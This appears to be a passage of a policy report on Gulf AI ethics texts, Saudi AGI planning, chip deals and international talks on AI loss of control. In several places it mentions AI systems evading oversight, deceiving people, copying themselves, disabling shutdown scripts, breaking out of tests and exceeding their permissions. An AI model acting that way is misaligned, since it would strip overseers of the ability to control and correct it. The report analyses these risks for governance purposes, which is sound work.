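### What Dubai did with its principles

Smart Dubai wrote detailed guidelines for only one of the four principles. According to its *Artificial Intelligence Principles & Ethics*, they expand on Ethics, which covers fairness, accountability, transparency and explainability. The clauses on controllability, deception and increasingly intelligent systems belong to the Security and Humanity principles, so developers got no comparable guidelines for them.

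Apolitical reports that the agency also set up an AI Ethics Advisory Board of legal, technology and ethics experts. The board was to steer the development of human-centred AI and encourage fairness, transparency and accountability. This stated task also followed the Ethics principle, though such a board could have drafted the plan for more intelligent systems.

An organisation using the self-assessment tool answers questions about its AI system and receives a score and recommendations. Dubai's Roads and Transport Authority went furthest by making the toolkit compulsory for all its AI systems. It tried the tool on 15 projects, which according to Song revealed ethical shortcomings that staff had missed. Digital Dubai's own AI Lab used it for every project in development, including a system that detects when emergency patients are getting worse, a service that helps parents find schools and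 a risk engine for customs declarations.

Song wrote the case study for a United Nations initiative while working at the Dubai Digital Authority, so its praise comes from inside the organisation. The account of the transport authority is still useful evidence because it is specific and shows that voluntary guidelines can become rules when an agency decides to apply them to itself. Song also cites 17,178 visits to the guidelines' web pages within a year as a measure of success, but visits don't show whether anyone followed the guidelines.

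None of these projects resembles AGI, and systems such as the customs engine don't require planning for superintelligence. Song lists later Dubai and federal texts on deepfakes, artificial data, generative AI and the use of AI in government services, but notes that the list is incomplete. Judging by their titles and descriptions, none of these texts appears to follow up on the clause about increasingly intelligent systems. The Security and Ethics principles influenced later federal policy, but this clause doesn't seem to have led to any institution or rule.

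### The federal guidelines of 2022

The federal AI Office drew on Dubai's work to write the UAE government's national guidelines, *AI Ethics* (2022). The guidelines repeat the Dubai clause on hurting, destroying and deceiving almost word for word and add four points that help explain it: AI should inform people, not manipulate them; nations should work together to avoid an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons; developers should cooperate so that nobody cuts corners on safety; and systems that inform important decisions should be impartial. The second point shows that "hurt" and "destroy" refer at least partly to weapons.

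The federal chapter on human-centred AI also keeps Dubai's wish to give AI systems human values. But it has no counterpart to the next clause in Dubai's principles, which is about increasingly intelligent systems and is the longest-term part of that text. The clause may have seemed too speculative for a guide to everyday use.

The federal guidelines are more practical than Dubai's principles in other respects:

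- For as long as a system is in use, people should be able to verify that it is secure and to control it, as far as technology allows.
- Designated people should be able to override or reverse the decisions of systems that significantly affect people's lives.
- Operators should have a tested fallback plan, with thresholds that tell them when to use it.
- AI should not make decisions about lethal force or life and death.
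- Humanity should keep the power to govern itself and make the final decision.

The first item has the same kind of exception as India's "as far as possible", but a narrower one. It refers only to technology, so a company can't cite cost as a reason not to comply. Both exceptions apply most to the systems that are hardest to control.

The guidelines also state that it should always be possible to shut down a harmful AI system "in the most extreme cases". This statement directly follows advice that parents, nurses and social workers should learn to notice AI's influence on people. It is evidently aimed at systems that manipulate emotions, but is broad enough to cover a model that resists its operators.

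The guidelines follow an international standard in defining AI as the ability to perform functions associated with human intelligence, "such as reasoning, learning and self-improvement". This definition treats self-improvement as a normal feature of the technology, as Russia's 2019 strategy treated automatic machine learning.

The guidelines are a poor fit for advanced research because they apply only to AI that makes or informs "significant decisions", meaning those that could greatly affect a person or society. They cover a bank's loan system but may not cover a model that is still in the laboratory. The Russian and Indian texts have the same gap.

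### The charter, foreign policy and "General AI"

The UAE government's *The UAE Charter for the Development & Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) has 12 principles and is much shorter than the federal guidelines. It describes human judgement as "irreplaceable" and calls for people to oversee AI to correct errors and bias. Its safety principle encourages "modifying or removing systems that pose risks". That could justify withdrawing a dangerous model, but the charter doesn't assign anyone to decide when the risk is high enough.

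The tenth principle, "Peaceful Coexistence with AI", is that technology should improve people's well-being without compromising human security or fundamental rights. The same requirement could apply to ordinary technologies such as cars. Although the title seems to present AI as a separate party, it is weak evidence by itself that Emirati officials expect AI to become an independent power.

Two months later, the UAE government's foreign-policy statement, *UAE Position on AI Policy* (2024), took a narrower view of safety. Its safety principle mainly concerns cybersecurity and international standards. The UAE also addresses misuse by supporting rules that would hold nations accountable for AI tools "intended to harm or destabilize nations". It wants "checkpoints" inside AI tools so that governments can verify that the tools comply with ethical standards. Like state control in the Russian code,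 these checkpoints are a form of state supervision, and officials could use them to look for dangerous behaviour or unwelcome opinions.

The English texts of the charter and the foreign-policy statement do not contain "AGI", "general AI", "superintelligence", "self-improving" or "loss of control". However, the glossary of the UAE government's white paper *Towards a Future of Responsible AI* (2025) defines "General AI" as a machine that can perform "any intellectual, physical, and even emotional task that a human being could".

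The Emirati definition is unusually demanding. A system that could do all the work of an office, including AI research, still wouldn't meet it if it couldn't repair a pipe or comfort a child. Most of the dangers people associate with AGI could therefore arrive before any machine met the definition. It's also unclear what would count as performing an emotional task, since a chatbot can already write a convincing letter of condolence.

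The white paper records a round table at the World Governments Summit, an annual meeting in the Emirates. The delegates included Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and the heads of Nvidia and Palantir. They considered current language models useful but unable to reason or plan, and expected that a major change in design would have to come first. This assessment already looked dated when the paper came out, perhaps because the meeting had taken place earlier. About a month before publication, Vladimir Putin had told his Moscow conference that reasoning models might lead to strong AI.

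It also treats fear as one of the biggest problems with AI and describes AI as "simply a tool". It attributes the fear partly to negative examples such as deepfakes and to decades of science fiction. The delegates saw real risks, including "bad actors" who move faster than everyone else, but found it more practical to regulate the use of AI than what goes into building it. India also prefers to regulate use.

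| Emirati document | Most relevant passage | Label under the ownership test | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dubai principles, 2019 | Plan for increasingly intelligent systems | Safety | Voluntary, though some agencies apply the toolkit to themselves |
| Federal guidelines, 2022 | Controllable systems, with override and shutdown | Safety | Non-binding |
| Charter, 2024 | Human oversight; remove systems that pose risks | Safety in a broad sense | Non-binding |
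| Position on AI policy, 2024 | National accountability for harmful tools; "indigenous" AI | Misuse and sovereignty | Statement of foreign policy |
| White paper, 2025 | Definition of "General AI" | Neither | Record of a discussion |

### Saudi Arabia's strategy and ethics principles

Saudi Arabia's AI policy is more centralised. The Saudi Data and AI Authority (SDAIA), created in 2019, writes strategy, issues ethical guidance and publishes studies. The *National Strategy for Data & AI* (2020) begins its history of the field with the Dartmouth workshop of 1956, whose organisers hoped that machines could simulate every feature of intelligence. The strategy's own goals were nearer-term. By 2030 the kingdom wanted to train about 20,000 specialists, attract around 75 billion riyals ($20 billion) of investment and rank among the top 15 countries in AI. The strategy's six dimensions include infrastructure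 for data and AI, and research that leads to innovation.

SDAIA's AI Ethics Principles of 2023 cover seven subjects, including fairness, humanity, reliability and safety, and accountability. They sort AI systems into four levels of risk, from little or none to unacceptable. Under the humanity principle, designers should not build AI that deceives or manipulates people. This resembles Dubai's clause, but it emphasizes what designers intend, so it may not cover a model that learned to deceive during training without anyone intending it to.

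In September 2024 SDAIA and ICESCO, the Islamic world's counterpart to UNESCO, launched the Riyadh Charter on AI for the Islamic World, which connects AI ethics with Islamic values. This appeal to religious values is closer to Putin's idea of worldview sovereignty than to engineers' concern about whether they can stop a system.

### The SDAIA study of AGI

SDAIA has also published a study devoted to AGI, *Foresight on the Governance of Artificial General Intelligence*. No Emirati, Indian or Japanese document described so far has AGI as its main subject. Al Riyadh Daily's *SDAIA Study Discloses Revolution of Artificial General Intelligence* reports that SDAIA distinguishes narrow AI, AGI and artificial superintelligence, and describes AGI as the level at which AI should perform tasks much as people do. Leaders MENA reports the definition as the ability to perform intellectual tasks at a human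 level, which is close to the usual one and omits the physical and emotional tasks included in the Emirati glossary.

The study cites some experts who expect AGI by 2030 and others who expect it between 2040 and 2060, and doesn't seem to choose between these forecasts. The difference matters a lot to a regulator, because a country with four years has to adapt its existing institutions, while one with thirty can train a generation of specialists first.

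The main risk in these accounts is that AI may advance quickly without adequate regulation. SDAIA finds that countries take different approaches and that none has a specific framework for AGI, so it wants them to coordinate. This worry would remain even if a Saudi company built the system, so it is broadly a safety concern. But "inadequate regulation" doesn't specify the harm that regulation should prevent, which could be mass unemployment, a cyberattack or a machine that nobody can switch off.

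Despite this worry, the authority argues strongly for AGI, which it thinks could bring scientific breakthroughs and economic growth. As evidence of global commitment, it cites Stargate, the American data-centre project, with about $500 billion "allocated for AGI development" in the newspaper's words. This is an overstatement, because Stargate's backers said they intended to spend $500 billion on data centres over several years, and companies will use much of that capacity for ordinary AI services.

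SDAIA released a report on agentic AI on 3 August 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority released report on agentic AI technologies* (2025). The report lists six core capabilities of agents, including reasoning, learning and taking action. Al Riyadh Daily's *SDAIA Highlights Dimensions, Developments, Global Landscape of Agentic AI* describes a roadmap to accelerate the use of agents across the Saudi economy. Like Japan's second plan, the report treats agents as something a country should adopt soon.

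### A Saudi date for AGI

A different authority has turned AGI into a target. The kingdom's Research, Development and Innovation Authority (RDIA) lists three "moonshot" goals, according to Middle East AI News' *AGI by 2050 tops Saudi R&D goals*:

| Goal | Date |
|---|---|
| Five "cognitive cities" that run on AI | 2040 |
| A large, fault-tolerant quantum computer | 2045 |
| Artificial general intelligence | 2050 |

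A goal in a research framework has less force than a Cabinet plan, but it can influence which projects get money. Russia's leaders also want to take part in a race for strong AI, but the Saudi authority is more specific than Putin because it names a year.

The choice of 2050 is odd, though. If the more optimistic experts in the SDAIA study are right, foreign laboratories will have AGI two decades before Saudi Arabia reaches its goal. The kingdom would then be building its own version of something it could already rent, for the sake of sovereignty. For the experts who expect slower progress, 2050 is about the middle of their range, and if they are right, Saudi researchers would be among the first to build AGI. RDIA may also have just chosen a distant round number. Whatever the reason, a 2050 target puts little pressure on officials to write safety rules now, and the slower forecast is also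 more comfortable for a regulator.

### Arabic models and "sovereign" AI

Both states want models that work well in Arabic and reflect local culture. Najwa Aaraj heads the Technology Innovation Institute (TII), the Abu Dhabi government's research centre that makes the Falcon models. She told the Emirati newspaper Aletihad that "sovereign AI capabilities" safeguard digital autonomy and help shape technologies "that reflect our values and identity". Like Putin, she worries both about being cut off and about foreign values.

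According to Saudi Gazette's *SDAIA study* (2026), SDAIA ranked Saudi Arabia first among countries developing Arabic language models in 2025 and published a roadmap for leading the field. SDAIA had built its own Arabic model, ALLaM, so it had a stake in the ranking.

A good Arabic model makes a country less dependent on foreign developers for language, but does little to reduce its dependence on foreign chips. The UAE government promises to speed up "indigenous AI tools" and names the companies that should provide them. G42 and AI71 sell AI to industry, and MGX invests in infrastructure and semiconductors, but none of them makes the advanced processors used to train the largest models.

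### American chips in Gulf data centres

The Gulf states get those processors on American terms. G42 prepared for these terms by selling its stakes in Chinese companies and agreeing to replace Chinese equipment before it could buy the processors in quantity. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 under an arrangement that the American and Emirati governments backed.

In May 2025, during Donald Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi, the United States and the UAE announced a campus for AI data centres with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts, roughly the output of five large nuclear reactors. G42 is building the campus, and American companies are to run the data centres and sell computing power from them. Part of the site is Stargate UAE, a project with OpenAI and other American firms. The UAE promised to bring its security rules closer to American ones and to prevent anyone from diverting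 the technology. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain, a company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. Both must meet strict security and reporting requirements.

These conditions reflect an American worry that chips, or remote access to them, will reach China. They concern who may use the hardware, so a customer could meet all of them and still train a model that disables its own shutdown script.

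The bargain gives the Gulf states a different kind of sovereignty from the kinds Russia and Japan seek. Russia wants self-sufficiency, and Japan wants to be able to change suppliers. The UAE and Saudi Arabia accept dependence on one supplier, the United States, and try to make it mutual, since American companies that have put expensive equipment in Abu Dhabi need Emirati land, electricity and goodwill. This resembles Japan's idea of indispensability, but the Gulf states depend more on the United States than it does on them. Chips already installed keep working if relations worsen, but they become outdated within a few years, and every new generation needs another American licence.

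Saudi officials have considered going further. In April 2025 the communications regulator published a draft law that would let some foreign-run data centres in the kingdom operate under another country's law, much as an embassy does. The draft is meant to reassure foreign governments and companies that their data would be safe. Under such a law, Saudi inspectors might also have no right to examine AI models running in those data centres.

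A state that hosts data centres has one simple form of control over the AI running in them, because it can cut off their electricity. India cannot do this to models that run in American data centres. But cutting the power stops a dangerous system only if no copy is running elsewhere, and an official would first need to learn that something was wrong. The American operator, or the company that owns the model, would probably know before the host state did.

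### Whether the ethics texts bind the state-backed companies

The federal guidelines cover public and private organisations, so G42, AI71 and TII fall within them. But the UAE government calls the guidelines "non-mandatory" and part of a "self-governing" toolkit, and the AI Office accepts no responsibility for their misuse. In 2022 the office was developing a seal of approval for safe and ethical AI companies and rules for federal purchases of AI, either of which could have given the guidelines more force. A purchasing rule is more promising than a seal because a company that ignores it can lose a contract.

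Falcon illustrates how loosely the principles apply. TII released it as open source, which the government's foreign-policy statement presents as a contribution to the world's AI community. The guidelines call for systems that stay controllable for as long as they are in use, but TII can't override or shut down the copies that other people have downloaded. TII could answer that more control isn't technically possible, or that other people operate the copies. The benefits of openness may well outweigh the loss of control for a model with Falcon's abilities, but the same answer would be much less satisfactory for a model that could improve itself.

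The guidelines also rule out letting AI make decisions about lethal force. A binding rule would matter here, because the foreign-policy statement lists defence among the industries for which AI71 and G42 provide AI. An American chip licence is stricter in form, since a company that breaks its terms can lose access to the hardware, but its purpose is to protect American interests, not to enforce Emirati ethics.

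Formal rules may matter less here than in countries where companies are independent of the state. Faisal Al Bannai attended the white paper's round table both as secretary general of the government council that oversees TII and as chairman of AI71, and a G42 executive was also present. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser, chairs G42, and Saudi Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs Humain. Either man could halt a project without citing an ethics code. But he would first need to know that a system had failed a test, and the Emirati guidelines leave most testing to the organisations that build and use the systems.

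## What these governments have agreed on jointly, and what they resist

Officials in Abu Dhabi or Tokyo can test local companies' models, but they have little say over a model trained in California or Hangzhou. If the effects of losing control over an AI system could spread from one country to another, each government depends partly on what the others promise. The six governments have joined several international texts on advanced AI since 2023, though not always the same ones, and none of these texts binds developers.

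### Declarations and resolutions

Twenty-eight countries, including China, India, Japan, Saudi Arabia and the UAE, signed the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023, as did the European Union. Britain, the host, had not invited Russia. The signatories saw deliberate misuse and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" as the two main sources of risk in frontier AI. They said the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", and that many AI risks were inherently international. They touched on sovereignty only by noting that countries' approaches might differ with their circumstances and laws.

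Six months later in Seoul, ministers from 27 countries and the EU were more specific. They described models that might evade human oversight by getting around safeguards, deceiving people, or copying and adapting themselves without permission. India, Japan, Saudi Arabia and the UAE endorsed the statement. China took part in the summit but did not endorse the statement. India and Japan left the risk of self-copying models out of the main domestic AI policy documents they later published.

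BRICS, a group of large emerging economies, issued a separate statement on AI governance at its summit in Rio de Janeiro in July 2025. Russia, China, India and the UAE are members, while Saudi Arabia takes part but has avoided confirming that it has joined. The leaders called for the United Nations to be at the centre of AI governance, respect for national sovereignty, and fairer access to technology for the Global South. They mentioned risks, but gave much more space to who governs AI and who benefits than to whether people can control it.

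At the UN, Russia was the most open about its objections. In September 2024 the General Assembly agreed to create a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI as part of the wider Pact for the Future. Russia proposed an amendment to bar the UN from intervening in matters within a state's domestic jurisdiction. The Assembly voted 143 to 7 not to consider it, and Russia then distanced itself from the pact.

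The Assembly set the terms for the panel and the dialogue in August 2025 without a vote, so all six governments accepted them. Both bodies deal only with civilian AI. The panel consists of 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity, and its annual report must be relevant to policy but may not prescribe it. The dialogue's list of topics includes human oversight but not loss of control. In February 2026, Russia and China voted to appoint the panel's members, and the United States voted against.

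The dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Graylin and colleagues report that it drew more than 1,500 submissions, in which most non-government groups ranked safety first while governments prioritised capacity building (skills, data and affordable computing power). A second session will follow in New York in May 2027, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*.

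| Text | Which of the six joined | On loss of control | On sovereignty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | All except Russia | "Issues of control" are a substantial risk | National approaches may differ |
| Seoul ministerial statement, May 2024 | India, Japan, Saudi Arabia, UAE | Models may evade oversight and copy themselves | Little |
| BRICS statement, July 2025 | China, India, Russia, UAE; Saudi Arabia's membership is unclear | Risks in general terms | A central theme |
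| UN resolution on the panel and dialogue, August 2025 | All six | Human oversight is a topic for discussion | The panel may not prescribe policy |

Russia signed neither of the two texts that deal with control most directly, and China signed only the vaguer of the two. All six endorsed the New Delhi declaration of February 2026, which doesn't mention control.

### China's proposals

Xi Jinping announced China's Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley summit. In it, China called for AI to remain always under human control, for testing based on a system's level of risk, and for technology that people can review, monitor and trace. China was using the phrase about human control nearly three years before Xi's speech in Shanghai.

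The same document is at least as firm about sovereignty. It calls for AI suppliers to respect the sovereignty and laws of the countries where they sell. It also opposes exclusive blocs, technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures", the usual Chinese term for sanctions and export controls.

China followed with a 13-point action plan in July 2025. Most of it concerns infrastructure, data, open source, standards and help for developing countries. On safety, it proposes risk assessments, a testing system, shared information about threats and emergency procedures. Several of these measures would help against loss of control, but the plan sets no limit on how capable a system may become.

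Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) at the same conference. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026, the day before Xi's speech, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended. WAICO has its headquarters in Shanghai. Graylin and colleagues name Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Serbia among the founding members. Their list is partial, but no major Western democracy joined.

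WAICO is an independent intergovernmental body that invokes the principles of the UN Charter. It focuses on training and access to data and computing power, mainly for the Global South. Xi also announced 5,000 training places over five years for people from developing countries, and cooperation centres with Southeast Asian and African states. None of these activities requires the power to test, license or restrict a model.

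Critics see WAICO as a rival to the UN, through which China could set standards and make poorer countries dependent on its technology before the UN agrees on anything binding. Tech Policy Press' *From Competition to Cooperation* describes the general pattern, in which governments turn to another institution or create a competing one. Others think WAICO could work with the AI fund that Guterres has proposed, since the two offer much the same help. Graylin thinks the critics are right about China's intentions, but the others are right about what WAICO will do. WAICO's published aims have little to do with systems that escape control.

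### The network of safety institutes

Japan is a founding member of a smaller, more technical group, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024. The other founding members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. In late 2025 the members dropped the word "safety" and renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

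Its members run joint tests and compare the results. In one exercise they tested models in ten languages, including Japanese, because safeguards that work in English may fail in other languages. In another they checked whether AI agents leaked sensitive information or helped with fraud and cyberattacks. This work is modest and mostly about misuse, but testers learn things from it that they could not learn from a declaration, such as why two laboratories get different results from the same model.

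The network can't order a company to change or withdraw a model either. Its main weakness for preventing loss of control is that China, which builds some of the world's most capable models, is not a member. India is not a founding member, although its 2025 guidelines expect the country's institute to take part in this kind of international work.

The Gulf states deal with both China and the United States. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) records that in May 2025 the Gulf states, Southeast Asian countries and China agreed to develop a joint framework for data security. That month, the UAE and the United States announced their data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi.

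### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The firmest understanding between the United States and China on AI is about nuclear weapons. Joe Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima in November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use them, and both governments included this in their accounts of the meeting. This narrow commitment doesn't rule out AI in the early-warning systems that warn of an attack, and a false alarm from such a system could lead a human to launch nuclear weapons by mistake.

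Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) listed among the next opportunities talks on military AI and a leaders' summit covering AI. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI at several meetings in 2026. After the first, in Beijing in May, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that the two countries would begin discussing AI and draw up a protocol, according to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?*.

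Chinese and US officials held talks on AI in September, shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington. Diplomats from the two countries had already held an AI dialogue in Geneva in May 2024, though Fortune's summary of Roytburg (2026), *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, calls the September talks their first. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the September talks as part of trade consultations. Economic officials discussed sharing information about AI risks and giving each other early warnings, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*.

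The talks are tied to trade, so safety is on the same agenda as tariffs and chips. That gives the negotiators more to bargain with, but a dispute over chips could also interrupt the safety talks.

Trump and Xi described their aims differently. Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026) quotes Trump as saying on 24 September that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", and that China did too. At the White House that day, Xi asked for continued dialogue, joint efforts against misuse, and human control of the technology, according to the Russian state news agency Sputnik. Xi did not propose a specific rule, so Trump was right that China wasn't demanding one, but Xi was asking for more than leaving things as they are.

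The visit produced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports no major breakthroughs, but notes that analysts valued the working groups because they could keep disputes from escalating.

At their next meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, the leaders agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump said they had discussed superintelligence but did not explain what he meant by the word. Bessent said the next day that both leaders wanted humans involved in military decisions made by AI. Xinhua's Chinese account includes neither the guardrails nor the military pledge. It reports that Xi proposed that the two countries guard against AI safety risks and ensure AI always remains under human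 control, but it does not describe this as a joint decision.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology, September | The leaders agreed to call it "super intelligence" | Beijing respects the American term but keeps "AI" in its own text |
| Next round of the dialogue | "By November" | "In November" |
| Incident channel | Agreed | Agreed |
| Guardrails, November | Agreed | Not mentioned |
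| Humans in military decisions, November | Agreed | Not mentioned |
| Human control of AI in general, November | Not among the points Bessent described | Xi asked for it |

ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the two September texts together. They are almost identical apart from the name and the date, which makes the November mismatch harder to explain as a difference in style. Beijing may have kept its summary short, or it may not regard the conversation as a commitment. It published the sentence on nuclear weapons in 2024, so it has no general objection to recording such promises.

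Bessent's wording is also ambiguous. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026) quotes him saying that humans should take part in "any military decisions" AI makes, and then that it should not act alone in "major military actions". The first statement would cover a drone that selects a target, while the second might cover only the start of a campaign. "Involved" could mean anything from approving each strike to supervising a screen. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the pledge will work.

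The guardrails are also bilateral at most. In Shenzhen, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Three days earlier, his Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those it rents in overseas data centres. Bessent said competition was unrelated to the military pledge, but he also called America's lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

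### Beijing's answer to the pacing proposal

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the American AI company Anthropic, published an essay calling for a worldwide slowdown in frontier AI development. He wrote that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months unless researchers agreed to slow down. He accepted that a global slowdown would require China's cooperation.

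In the same essay, Amodei called a Chinese lead in AI a grave danger and supported continued limits on sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. He wanted democracies to stay as far ahead of autocracies as possible. From Beijing's point of view, an equal slowdown would keep Chinese laboratories behind American ones, and the chip limits would put them further behind.

Two days later, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun replied that everyone should work together on AI and that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance (Castillo and Chan, 2026, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*). The state-run Global Times had already dismissed the essay as a veiled attempt to hold China back.

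Guo didn't argue that loss of control was impossible, or that frontier AI was advancing at the right speed. On the day he spoke, TC260 released version 3.0 of its framework, which warns about recursive self-improvement. The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026) quotes the researcher Gabriel Wagner as saying that Amodei and the Chinese government have more common ground than people might assume. Lian Jye Su of the technology research group Omdia said Beijing refused because it sees AI as a "core sovereignty capability" and won't risk the progress it has made in catching up.

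Washington had made no equal offer, so the episode doesn't show how China would respond to one. The day before Guo's remarks, Trump had played down calls for a slowdown and said that "whoever wins AI, wins". Chinese officials would probably be reluctant to accept even an equal offer, since the frameworks and speeches treat fast development as a goal. Still, a slowdown can be discussed publicly in China. In October the Chinese press carried an interview with Nicolas Miailhe, a co-founder of the group AI Safety Connect, who argued for slowing down without stopping and separated the idea from any plan to keep America ahead (Zhang, 2026, *米埃勒：AI若有20%的概率毁灭人类，我们该怎么办？*). The interview is weak evidence of official opinion, since Miailhe was a foreign guest at a conference.

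### Does a shared danger lead to joint limits?

One argument for optimism about a treaty is that these governments will accept joint limits because they acknowledge that loss of control would cross borders.

The first premise is true of the worst cases. If a model copied itself to servers in several countries, no single country could remove it alone. A model that breaks out of a test and hacks outside systems, as TC260 describes, could easily reach systems abroad. But officials also use "loss of control" for smaller failures that can remain domestic, such as an agent that exceeds its permissions inside one company or a faulty group of robots in one warehouse.

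The second premise is partly true. In China, the *Qiushi* essay lists models breaking away from human constraint among cross-border risks. Japan helped write the warning about self-copying models in the Hiroshima code. India's guidelines describe loss of control mainly as a threat to public order at home, while the Saudi study of AGI asks countries to coordinate without saying exactly what harm they should prevent. Russia has said the least. Its ethics code mentions threats from strong AI, and Putin wants to list actions that agents may not take, but both concern matters inside Russia.

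Even if both premises were fully true, the conclusion would not follow, because two governments may each prefer a joint slowdown to a race and still keep racing. The worst outcome for either is to slow down alone, so each needs a way to see that the other has slowed down. Miailhe makes this point about the United States and China. Graylin heard the same worry in Shanghai, where people in the Chinese industry were willing to cooperate but doubted that Washington would honour an agreement.

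A government can sincerely describe a danger as catastrophic and still do very little to prevent it if it thinks the danger is unlikely or far away. CAICT, the Chinese research institute, ranked loss of control as a medium-low priority in 2025 because it considered the danger remote. India's committee told regulators to put present harms first.

The argument for optimism can be partly repaired. Winning a race is worthless if the winner can't control what it has built, so a government that expected to lose control would have reason to hold back even if its rivals did not. None of the six has announced that it will hold back for this reason, probably because their leaders think either that they could control their own systems or that the problem is still some years away. A serious accident that changed their minds could make limits acceptable much faster than another declaration would.

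All of these governments support human control of AI in some document, but several would not vote even for a report that might lead to rules on autonomous weapons. In December 2023 the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on these weapons, which mainly asked the Secretary-General to collect countries' views for the report. Japan voted in favour; China, Saudi Arabia and the UAE abstained; and Russia and India voted against.

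The argument therefore supports only a weaker conclusion, that these governments may accept a joint measure that barely slows them in the race, or one that others can't exploit. The understanding on nuclear weapons is such a measure because neither side wants to let a machine start a nuclear war, whatever the other side does.

### Five measures, from least to most intrusive

The table ranks possible measures by how much a government would have to reveal or give up.

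| Measure | Documents that support it | Documents that stand in the way | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared definitions | Chinese Foreign Ministry's call for discussion and consensus on terms | American and Chinese texts use different names for the technology | Not agreed |
| Incident alerts | American and Chinese texts of September 2026; China's 2025 action plan | None excludes them | Agreed in principle |
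| Exchange of test methods | China's 2023 initiative; Japan's second AI plan; India's guidelines | None excludes it, but China and Russia are outside the network of institutes | Under way between Japan and its partners |
| Agreed red lines | Nuclear understanding of 2024; *Qiushi* essay | Trump's opposition to global rules | One narrow line on record |
| Limits with inspection | None | Beijing's reply to the pacing proposal; Putin's warning against excessive bans; India's preference for voluntary measures | None |

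#### Shared definitions

Before the September talks, the China specialist Paul Triolo expected the US and China to try to agree on basic definitions, such as what counts as a frontier model, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*. The published results contain no such definition, and the governments did not agree on a name. The Chinese spokesperson quoted by CCTV News suggested that countries discuss the question as the technology develops.

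Definitions require little from governments, but the other four measures depend on them. The Emirati definition of "General AI" covers only machines that can do physical and emotional tasks as well as intellectual ones, so a limit on AGI could allow the UAE to build systems that Saudi Arabia would have to stop building. Negotiators could avoid this problem by describing specific abilities, such as a system's ability to copy itself to another server or disable a shutdown script, which engineers can test for without defining intelligence.

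#### Incident alerts

This measure has the firmest support, because Washington and Beijing published nearly the same sentence about it. The channel still needs rules on what counts as an incident, how quickly to report it and who responds. One session at the Shanghai conference proposed a common list of incident types, a standard reporting form and thresholds for urgent cases. Graylin and colleagues say the channel is modeled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, in which the American and Soviet navies set rules for avoiding collisions while remaining enemies.

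A channel also doesn't help if one side refuses to use it, as when China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart in February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. In an AI incident, the company that runs the model will usually know first, and its government may have nothing to report unless domestic law requires the company to tell it. A state may also keep quiet about an accident that exposes a weakness in its own systems.

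#### Exchange of test methods

Chinese texts call for international work on testing. Several people in Shanghai told Graylin, unprompted, that they would like an international standard for safety evaluation, and compared it to the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear watchdog. If countries recognised one another's results, a developer would not have to repeat the same test in every market.

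This measure is less intrusive than it sounds because a government can share its test methods without sharing the results. But some methods are dangerous to share. For example, a good test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon contains clues about how to make one. Tests for shutdown and deception carry less of that risk, so they would be better to start with, although developers could train a model to pass a test that everyone knows.

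Bureaucracy may be the harder problem. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that in both the United States and China, the people who know how to test advanced models often lack authority, while those with authority can't evaluate the models. Engineers might therefore agree on a testing method that ministries don't adopt, or ministers might announce a standard that engineers can't apply.

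#### Agreed red lines

A red line is a promise never to do something, such as letting AI decide to use nuclear weapons. Qing Yuan calls for safety red lines in *Qiushi* but does not say what they should be. Miailhe wants the United States and China to agree on red lines covering loss of control and malicious use, but thinks governments first need ways to check and enforce them. He suggests starting with incident monitoring, much as France and West Germany started with coal and steel before attempting wider European integration.

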